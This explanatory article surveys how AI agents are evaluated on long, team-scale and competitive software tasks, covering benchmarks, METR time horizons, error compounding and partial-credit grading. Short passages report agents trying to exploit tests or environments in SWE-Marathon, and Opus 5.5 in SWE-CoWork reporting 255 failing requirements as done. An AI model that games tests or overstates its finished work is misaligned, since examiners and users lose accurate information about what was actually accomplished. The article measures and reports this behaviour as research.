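# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks, in teams and in competition

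## What is a team-scale evaluation, and why was it needed?

A team-scale evaluation tests artificial intelligence (AI) on work that people usually spread over several days or share among several colleagues. Examples include building a web application from a written specification and getting reviewers to approve a change to a large program. Most earlier tests of AI consisted of separate questions, each with an answer that the examiner already knew. "Team-scale" refers to the size of the work. A single AI system may do all of it, or several may divide it between them or compete at it. Much of the research concerns software, partly because an examiner can run a finished program to see whether it works, which is not possible with a legal opinion or a marketing plan.

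### The basic terms

The systems under test are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is all the text it can refer to at once, including the answer it is writing. *Context windows*, by the AI company Anthropic, compares this to a "working memory". Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages of text, so the million-token window of the company's Claude Fable 5.2 holds roughly 2,500 pages. That is a lot of room for a conversation but less so for a week of work, in which the contents of every file, the output of every command and every error message take up space.

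An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or reaches a limit. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, carries out the commands and sets the limits. A score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the scaffold can change it a lot. In *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with the standard scaffold, and 38.3% when the scaffold preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

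A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on equal terms. For programming tasks, the score usually depends on tests, which are short programs that run the finished code and check what it does. The agent cannot see hidden tests while it works, so it has to solve the problem from the description and cannot write code that only passes the tests.

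### From one question to one repository

A small fix to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, shows what successive kinds of benchmark measure. Django checks each new user name against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python marks the end of the text but also allows a line break just before it, so a site could accept a user name ending in an invisible line break. Robert Grosse reported the fault in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The fix replaced the dollar sign with a stricter end marker in two places.

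An examiner could turn this into a single question by asking what a dollar sign matches in a Python regular expression. A correct answer shows that the model can state the fact, but not that it would notice the fault in a program that nobody had flagged.

The next step was to ask the model for one working function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, each with a description of the function and an average of 7.7 tests. People wrote the problems by hand because the models had already trained on much of the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their work. A problem of this kind would give the model a description of a valid user name and an empty function to fill in. The model now has to produce code that runs, but the examiner has already decided what the function should do and where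 it goes, and there is no surrounding program that the new code could break.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set tasks within existing programs. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected changes that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request), and that altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, including the Django repair.

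In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole program from before the repair, and returns a patch that lists the lines to remove and insert. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, which would overflow a context window of a million tokens even at three tokens a line. The average human solution changes 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

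To score a patch, the examiner applies it and runs two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the unrepaired program and must pass on the repaired one. Tests in the second set pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else. The median task has 51 tests in this second set. If any test in either set fails after the repair, the task counts as unsolved. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

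In a later version of Django, the user-name tests in *test_validators.py* include a list of names that the check must reject, such as "trailingnewline" with a line break after it, and a list that it must accept, such as "joe" and "René". The old pattern fails on the first list, and a crude repair that allowed only unaccented letters would fail on "René". The file also tests Django's password rules, so a patch that broke those would fail too. The tests don't depend on how the programmer wrote the pattern, so Grosse's suggestion would pass even though it differs slightly from the version that Django adopted.

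In 2023 the best model in the main comparison, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch from those rather than working as an agent. Poor searching explains only part of the failure, since Claude 2 still solved just 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human solution had changed. Agents have since scored much higher, with the best reaching 80.9% by February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after expert review.

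### Why a higher score stopped being informative

When every strong model scores near the top of a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer rank them. Jimenez and colleagues described existing tests as saturated in 2023, and their own benchmark was saturated within about two years. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. The faults affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those tasks cannot be solved from the description alone, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, and the leading models were already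 close to it.

Some models may have seen the repairs in training, since the repairs are public and models train on public code. Given only the identification number of the user-name task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the complete Django repair, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests reject good repairs and others accept incomplete ones, so a score can be too low or too high.

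Cleaner tasks of the same form would still leave out much of what programmers do. In SWE-bench, somebody else has already found the problem and written it up. Grosse's report names the part of the program at fault and suggests a new pattern, so the agent has little left to decide. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers mostly pursue broad goals, such as keeping more users or cutting costs. Developers have to work out which changes would help, try them, and look at the results.

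An agent's early mistake can also spread through everything it does afterwards, as Anthropic points out. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error will finish the job correctly only about 37% of the time. Real agents can repair their errors, but a short question gives them no chance to show it. OpenAI's *Subagents* also warns that a session can become less reliable as logs and other intermediate output bury the useful information in the context window.

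Benchmarks of long tasks are meant to capture this. A long task needs hours of work or many dependent steps. Terminal-Bench, an example cited by Anthropic, includes jobs such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. Vibe Code Bench, from the testing company Vals AI, requires a complete, working installation of a web application, with a database, an interface and the code that connects them. The specification might require only that visitors can register. The agent would have to realise that user names need checking, write the check, and make sure that the rest of the application complies with it. "Long" refers to the amount of work rather than the elapsed time. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI reported that a single agent running OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol at medium effort typically finished an application in about 12 minutes.

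### Bringing the colleagues back

Even the two-line Django repair involved several people. After Grosse's report, another developer took on the job, and a reviewer pointed out that the new tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The developer found that the old pattern already rejected such names and undid that part of the change. SWE-bench preserves only the outcome of this exchange. OpenAI traces some of the broken tasks to missing discussions of this kind. Programmers wrote the issues and tests for one another, often during long discussions, and without those discussions the issues and tests do not always match.

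Wang, Yuan and Jiang (2026) observe in *SWE-Team-Bench* that later coding benchmarks added languages, longer tasks and commercial projects but still assumed that a single agent sees all the evidence and decides alone when the work is done. They rebuilt 246 SWE-bench issues as tasks for four or five agents, each of which acts for a different person and holds notes that the others cannot read. Only one agent may edit the program, and only one other may submit the result. If the user-name repair took this form, the agents would have to communicate as well as produce a good patch. The reviewer's question about the start of the name would have to reach the agent that writes the code, and the answer would have to come back before anyone approved the change.

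OpenAI and Anthropic both now sell systems in which a lead agent divides the work, hands parts to other agents and assembles the results. OpenAI offers this to developers as a trial feature of its GPT-6.2 models, with three subordinate agents working at once by default, and the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT uses the same method. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has subordinate agents that report back to the main one. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* also describes an experimental team mode, off by default, in which agents can share a task list and message each other directly. Both companies advise using one agent when each step depends on the last, and warn that more agents use more tokens.

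### Three arrangements

The word "multi-agent" is confusing because writers use it for both cooperation and rivalry. Asking what the agents share helps clarify which one is meant.

When one agent works alone on a long task, such as building a Vibe Code Bench application, it has nothing to share with other agents. The score reflects how well a single model, with its scaffold, plans, remembers and corrects itself.

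The agents in a cooperating team share one result. Vals AI gave the same applications to teams, each with a lead agent and up to five others at a time, and graded the finished product in the same way. Wang and colleagues likewise describe their setting as cooperative, with no adversary. A low team score is harder to interpret than a low individual score, because the agents may lack the skill for the task, or they may have the skill but lose something when they pass work to one another. To tell which, researchers need a single-agent baseline, which is the result of one agent doing the team's whole task.

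When agents compete, each gets its own result, and one agent's win is another's loss, so scores are relative. An agent can rise in the rankings because its opponents are weak, or fall because a stronger one has entered, even if its own work hasn't changed.

CodeClash uses this last arrangement. Each competitor is a single agent that improves its own program between rounds, and the programs play against each other. Such a contest can also be long, and Yang and colleagues designed theirs partly to show how agents maintain a program over many rounds. But the competitors never divide a job or combine their work, so ranking high in CodeClash is not evidence that an agent would work well in a team.

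## How is a long task built, and how is its length measured?

A long task needs a goal that takes many hours to reach and a test that the agent cannot pass by taking a shortcut. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 such tasks, each of which would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve copying or translating an existing program, five involve cloning a product such as Slack or Excel, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems.

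One task is to build a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine code. The agent receives a starting set of files and written instructions that describe the result but not the method. Most tasks also include some visible tests, because engineers normally get feedback as they work, and without it the instructions would need far more detail. The agent has two to ten hours, depending on the task, and does not know the limit. In the compiler task, 896 hidden tests then compare the agent's compiler with gcc, an established C compiler.

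Each task has a reference solution, written by a person, to show that the task is possible. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues checked that this solution passed the hidden tests and that an agent that did nothing failed them. They also ran a few trial attempts and read the logs for signs of ambiguous instructions or broken tests. Another agent looked for ways to pass without doing the work, such as finding the solution online or handing the job to a forbidden program (for the compiler task, this would probably be gcc). All this takes a lot of labour. By comparison, SWE-bench, which reuses repairs that programmers had already made, has more than a hundred times as many tasks.

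### Steps, tokens and hours

A task's length can be measured by its number of steps, but that number depends on what counts as a step. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that one command can change hundreds of files, whereas finding a single fault can take many commands. An agent that repeats itself also makes a short task look long. In one SWE-Marathon attempt, the agent took the same action 877 times in a row.

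A step count also leaves out how the steps depend on one another. Renaming 100 unrelated items takes 100 steps, but a mistake in one does not affect the rest. Changing how an application stores its data may take only four stages, each building on the one before. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how many stages a task requires and how many lie on its longest chain of dependent stages.

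Tokens are easy to count and determine much of the cost, but the number used depends as much on the agent and its scaffold as on the task. SWE-Marathon attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the median was 7.6 million because a few very large attempts, the largest using 877.4 million, pulled up the average. The models wrote about 0.5% of the total. Most of the rest was repetition, since the scaffold sends the instructions and history to the model again with every request. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens with an open-source scaffold called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million with OpenAI's own Codex. Using more tokens was not associated with better results. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

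Human working time does not depend on the agent, and most people have a sense of what a day's work is, but the time varies with who does the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people on repairs to their own organisation's software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. People and models also find different things hard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) cites simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly and models may fail, and routine calculations, which would take a person a very long time but a model almost none.

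### From timed people to a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. They first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took them 56 minutes, and the longest task takes about 30 hours.

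The researchers then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. A single slow attempt affects this less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

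Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, success meant reaching a standard based on human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Their formula is equivalent to:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

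Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half. For an agent with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.86, the formula predicts 86% success on a one-hour task and 28% on a 24-hour task. This agent's 80% horizon would be about 1.6 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

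They then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so two hours is the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. Somebody who knew the program well might need much less.

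### Estimates beyond a working day

The method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and in early 2026 the suite began to run short of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also notes that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

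*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a suite that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR raised the upper limit of its scale partly by estimating, rather than measuring, most of the human times in the new suite. The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

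Outside analysts have checked how much the estimates depend on the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, though it could still be wrong if stronger people tended to get the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

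The same multiple of time can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

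Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than those measured on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results, all at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of work, since METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. That difference is also a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what an agent can do in an office.

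### How errors add up

In the earlier example of 100 steps with a 99% chance of success at each, the chances multiply to about 37%. Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's results, with time in place of steps. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its 50% horizon then works like a half-life, with the chance of success halving each time the task gets longer by one horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

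The predicted success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours therefore completes a one-hour task about 92% of the time. Its 80% horizon is 0.322 times its 50% horizon, or about 2.6 hours, and its 99% horizon is only about seven minutes. The table compares these predictions with those of the logistic curve above for the same agent.

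| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 86% |
| 2.6 hours | 80% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 28% |

Ord judged that the two kinds of curve fit METR's 2025 data about equally well. In this example, the curves differ most at task lengths well beyond the horizon, where METR has had the fewest tasks for the strongest models it tests.

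A constant failure rate implies that a mistake is final, but agents can notice mistakes and repair them. If the agent in the 100-step example repaired half of its errors, its chance of finishing would rise from 37% to about 61%, and if it repaired nine in ten, the chance would rise to about 90%. Models seem to have improved at this. Kwa and colleagues read the logs of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1.

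People also do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the same pattern could appear if each person had a constant failure rate and some were more able than others, because the more able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

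Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, its results would be mixed on nearly all of them. So a 50% success rate depends a good deal on which tasks the agent can do, as well as on chance in each attempt.

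### What the length itself adds

If failures on long tasks came only from the accumulation of ordinary errors, researchers could predict the results from short tasks and avoid the expense of running long ones. Peng and colleagues propose a way to test this, though their paper argues for the method and does not apply it. The examiner divides a long task into stages, each with its own test, and starts the agent at each stage with all the earlier work correctly done. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task, which the examiner compares with the agent's actual success rate when it works from start to finish.

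In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The expected rate for all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If the agent completes the whole job 41% of the time, the job's length has only added more chances to fail. A rate of only 10% would mean that something else is also causing failures. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the observed rate, which here is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better over the whole task than its separate results predict, perhaps because it recovers from errors.

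The residual could have several causes. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the program, the long history may distract it, or it may have lost track of the goal. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues describe, tests the effect of earlier edits with chains of related repairs, 304 in all. Agents solved 58.9% of the repairs when each started from a correct program, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. Of the 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on repairs that the same systems could make from a correct program. This is good evidence that agents' own earlier work makes later work harder.

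On SWE-Milestone, another benchmark in their review, scores dropped more, from about 80% or more on separate stages to at most 38% when agents worked continuously. Ordinary errors building up across dependent stages may explain part of that drop, but nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each chain of stages to check.

A weakness of the method is that the result depends on how the examiner divides the task. Starting an agent at the third stage can reveal how to break the problem down, and working that out is part of what makes the full task hard. Two reasonable divisions could even give residuals of opposite sign, so Peng and colleagues advise drawing a conclusion only if the sign is the same across all the divisions chosen in advance. The residual is also unstable when success rates are close to zero, which is a problem for the hardest long tasks.

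### Results from SWE-Marathon

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each of the 20 tasks, or 1,300 attempts in total. Every combination scored below 30%. These scores date from June 2026. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, which limits how many anyone can run. With 100 attempts per combination, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

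A model judge sorted 526 of the failures, from half of the tasks, by cause. The agent submitted code that did not work in 42% of them, ran out of time in 31%, and stopped too early in 8%. In all but two of the 526, the judge found signs that the agent had not checked its work properly, so better testing might have exposed the fault before submission.

Attempts with long histories also tended to fail. When a history grew too long, the Terminus 2 scaffold replaced it with a summary. None of the 71 attempts in which this happened passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Summarising may have removed something the agent needed. But as Peng and colleagues point out, these attempts may already have been going badly, and only an experiment that varied the summarising alone could show whether it caused the failures.

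The agent tried to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of attempts, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a way round the tests. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions. Among the models with the most attempts, the rate of such submissions ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. The true rate may be higher, because the audit could find only exploits that left a trace.

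### When several people share the hours

METR timed people who worked alone, so the person-hours a task took were the same as the elapsed working hours. For a team, the two can differ. Suppose a project needs 8 hours of design, then four independent parts of 6 hours each, then 8 hours to join the parts. One person needs 40 hours. Four people still need 40 person-hours, but they can finish in 22 hours if they build the parts at the same time. If each of them also spends two hours in meetings before the parts begin, the project takes 48 person-hours and 24 elapsed hours. Calling the project a "40-hour task" leaves unclear which of these figures an agent team should be compared with.

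METR avoids part of the problem by excluding work that splits up easily. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. But usually only part of a large project can be split up this way. AI Productivity reports that Cotra predicted horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 but warned that "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down" at that scale. It adds that a month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks, many of which can be done in parallel.

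The right figure depends on the question. The 22 elapsed hours matter for a deadline, and adding workers cannot make the task shorter than its longest chain of dependent stages. The chance of success depends on the 40 person-hours, because every part has to work. With a constant failure rate and an eight-hour horizon, 40 hours of work would succeed about 3% of the time, but calculating from the elapsed time would give 15%. A team can do better than 3% if it tests each part separately and redoes the ones that fail, which is easier when the parts are independent.

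## How is long work graded?

After several hours of work, an agent has usually done part of the task, and the examiner has to score that partial work. The main methods are hidden tests, points for completed stages, written criteria that a model applies, and measured quantities such as speed or profit. Many benchmarks combine them. The choice of method matters more for long tasks than for short ones because long tasks can be partly right in more ways.

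### Hidden tests

Hidden tests catch code that looks right but doesn't work, and changes that break existing features. But they cover only the behaviour their writers thought to check. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or too tangled to change safely. Some newer benchmarks therefore also grade how easy the code is to maintain, as *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) notes.

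A test can also reject good work, as the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified did. The usual safeguard is to check that a reference solution passes, but this shows only that the tests accept one solution. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* describes two further checks. Its system, SessionFarmer, builds tasks from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and writes its own tests because such sessions rarely include usable ones. It runs the tests on mutants, which are copies of the program with deliberate faults. A test is too weak if it passes on a mutant it should catch. The system also runs the tests on the work of a "blind" solver. If a sound solution fails, the test may require something the task description leaves out.

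People can review the tests too, but they miss things. Experts had reviewed SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's engineers found its faults. When researchers find a broken task, they should remove it rather than count it as a failure. *MemTrace* (2026) left out two of the 48 tasks in the SWE-EVO benchmark for this reason.

### What "fully completed" required in SWE-CoWork

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as employees of a simulated software company. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real program. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to find out the rest from workplace records and 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of the answer, and some of the evidence conflicts. A language model plays the colleagues, so the benchmark tests only one agent at a time.

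The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), and the agent has eight hours for each task. As in SWE-bench, some of the tests fail on the original program, and the main measure is the share of these "fail-to-pass" tests that the finished program passes.

The two leading models passed about 63% of these tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed eight assignments, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. These differences are too small to show that either model is better. None of the other nine models completed more than one assignment.

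An assignment counted as fully completed only if every test passed. The agent had to meet all the requirements without breaking anything that already worked, as Antipov (2026) explains in the Russian news report *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*. An agent could therefore do hours of good work and still not complete the assignment because it missed one requirement.

This standard is harder to meet on larger jobs, because the risk of failure builds up across requirements as it does across steps. Strict grading also magnifies the effect of the examiner's mistakes. One faulty test can make an entire assignment impossible to pass while hardly changing the percentage of tests passed.

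To find out how much of the difficulty came from gathering information, Lei and colleagues gave two models the complete requirements at the start. The models passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests but completed the same number of assignments. Missing information therefore explained some of the failed tests, but something else kept the agents from finishing. Cornelißen reports that, in 56% of the failed tests that researchers could link to a requirement, Opus 5.5 had known the requirement but implemented it incorrectly.

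The agents' own reports were unreliable too. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests, so an examiner who relied on the handoff notes would have overrated the work.

Strict grading doesn't always produce such low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of them, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The tasks mostly involve following company procedures rather than writing new software, so the two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable.

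### Partial credit

Partial credit gives points for completed parts of an unfinished task. The examiner divides the task into stages, often called milestones, checks each one and adds up the points. The score depends on how many points each stage is worth.

Suppose two agents each build an online shop with ten parts. The first four are the database, user accounts, product catalogue and shopping basket, and each depends on the one before. Two branches then build on the basket. One adds reviews, wish lists, recommendations and sales reports, in that order, and the other adds payment and then delivery. Agent A finishes the first four parts and the whole reviews branch, which makes eight parts. Agent B finishes the first four parts, payment and delivery, which makes six.

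The shop's owner mainly wants to sell things, so a value-weighted scheme might give 30 points each to payment and delivery and 5 to each of the other eight parts.

| Grading method | Agent A (8 parts) | Agent B (6 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Equal weights | 80% | 60% |
| Value-weighted | 40% | 80% |

All-or-nothing grading gives the agents the same score. Equal weights put A ahead, even though A's shop can't take a payment, and value weights put B ahead. Neither set of weights is wrong in itself, but value weights come closer to what this owner would pay for.

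The weights could reverse the order only because the work branched. If the ten parts had formed a single chain, an agent that finished eight would have done everything that an agent with six had done, plus two more, and would have scored higher under any positive weights.

All-or-nothing grading can also reverse the ranking that partial credit gives when scores are averaged over several tasks. Suppose agent A finishes eight of ten parts in each of three projects, while agent B finishes six, six and ten. If each part counts equally, A averages 80% and B about 73% with partial credit. Under all-or-nothing grading, A scores zero and B scores 33%. Someone who needs finished products would prefer B, but someone with a programmer who can finish the work might prefer A.

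Partial credit shows how far an agent got, which is useful when few agents finish. It can also make unusable work look nearly done, because the early stages may be the easiest. An agent that takes a sensible but unexpected route may lose points for skipping stages that the examiner thought necessary. Checking the stages against a reference solution shows that full marks are possible, but not that work earning 80% of the points has 80% of the value. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people what the unfinished work was worth to them, or how long it would take to complete.

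The gap between partial and full scores varies a lot between benchmarks. On *TheAgentCompany*, an earlier simulated workplace, the best model fully completed 24% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the average score on a Stripe test of payment integrations was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. A single percentage can therefore mislead readers unless the examiner explains whether it includes partial credit.

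### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses partial credit to study tasks that agents rarely finish. Its 46 tasks cover nine categories, including software, scientific computing, image analysis and games. The agent works entirely through a terminal, typing commands and reading the results. In one task, the agent repairs a program that measures floods from satellite pictures. In another, it plays chess against a much stronger program, and its score depends on how long it survives.

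The researchers generated 120 candidate tasks and kept 46. They adjusted the difficulty by repeatedly running one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a 90-minute time limit. For the repair tasks, they built a complete project and deliberately broke it, and their own solution had to earn full marks on the hidden checks.

At the end of each run, an automatic grader gives every stage a score between 0 and 1. Some stages simply pass or fail, for example according to whether a service responds. Others earn a fraction, such as the share of game levels completed or a score that falls as a result moves further from the correct figure. The task score is a weighted average:

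R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here r is the score for a stage, w is its weight and k is the number of stages. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal can count for more. With three equally weighted stages scoring 1, 1 and 0.4, the task score is 0.8. If the last stage counts double, the score falls to 0.7.

In their main results, Li and colleagues count a task as solved if its score is at least 0.95. A model can fall slightly short and still pass, but it usually can't miss a whole stage, since missing one of five equal stages leaves a score of 0.8. They also report how many tasks earned a perfect score. They ran 17 models once on each task, for a total of 782 runs.

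| Score required | Best model (Grok 4.5) | Average of 17 models | Models that solved nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 28.3% | 6.4% | 2 |
| 1.0 | 19.6% | 3.2% | 10 |

Requiring a perfect score halves the average pass rate and leaves ten models tied at zero, which makes the results much less useful for comparing the weaker models. Grok 4.5, from xAI, drops from 13 solved tasks to nine but stays in first place.

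The scores separate those models better. Only 50 runs reached 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, including 90 that scored between 0.75 and 0.95. One model, Kimi K2.6, never reached 0.95 but came close five times, once with a score of 0.94. All-or-nothing grading would give it the same result as a model that made no progress.

Ranking the models by average score gives a somewhat different order from ranking them by tasks solved (rank correlation 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order). Grok 4.5 ranked first on both, with an average score of 0.51.

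The partial scores also help explain why runs fail. In 79% of the unsolved runs that Li and colleagues classified, the 90-minute limit expired while the agent was still working. Each model's timed-out runs had an average partial score between 0.10 and 0.35, so most probably needed much more than a few extra minutes. The benchmark therefore measures speed as well as skill, and a longer limit could change the ranking.

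Agents chose to stop in 124 unsolved runs, and in 14 of these the score was already at least 0.75. Li and colleagues attribute these "false finishes" to poor checking by agents that thought they had finished. That is plausible, but seven of the models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, so the instructions may also have left the remaining requirements unclear.

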